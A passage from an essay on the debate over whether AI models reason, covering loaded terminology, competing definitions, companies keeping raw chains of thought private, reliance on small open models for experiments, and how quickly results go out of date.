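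Quanta Magazine applies the complaint about wishful names to "reasoning", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens". The complaint is fair, and replacing such names with neutral labels is useful. If we call the text before the answer G0034, it is still true that erasing it ruins performance on some problems and hardly matters on others. But sceptics' terms should have to pass the same test, because "mumbling", "approximate retrieval" and "bag of heuristics" suggest that the process is shallow before anybody has shown it.

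Definitions cause disagreement in the same way. Bubeck says that a model reasons, while Linzen asks for reliable algorithms, but they may agree on every result and differ only over which results are required to call something reasoning. A definition can be unhelpful but not false, and the two sides usually disagree less once each says what would count as failure.

### Evidence that is hidden, small or out of date

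The remaining questions are empirical, and outsiders cannot easily settle them because the leading companies keep their reasoning models' raw chains of thought private. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone can look at the reasoning behind the unit distance proof, but the public can see only a rewritten summary. Readers can use it to check that the argument is sound, but not to find out how many dead ends the model tried or whether the written steps led to the result.

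Researchers therefore experiment on models whose internals they can inspect, which are usually much smaller. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures in such models may not carry over to the newest products. Favourable findings may not carry over either, since the best evidence of planning and two-step recall comes from a model released in 2024. Companies could settle some of the disagreement by letting outsiders run the same experiments on their strongest models.

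Results also go out of date while people are still arguing about them. Gowers addressed his post to readers in "the distant future (a month from now, say)", and his observation that the famous results were mostly counterexamples held for about three months. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus forecasters in July still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the proof appeared they expected it in 2035. A test score describes one model at one time, but theorems about what a task requires, such as those on transformers that answer without a chain of thought, stay true when a new model comes out.
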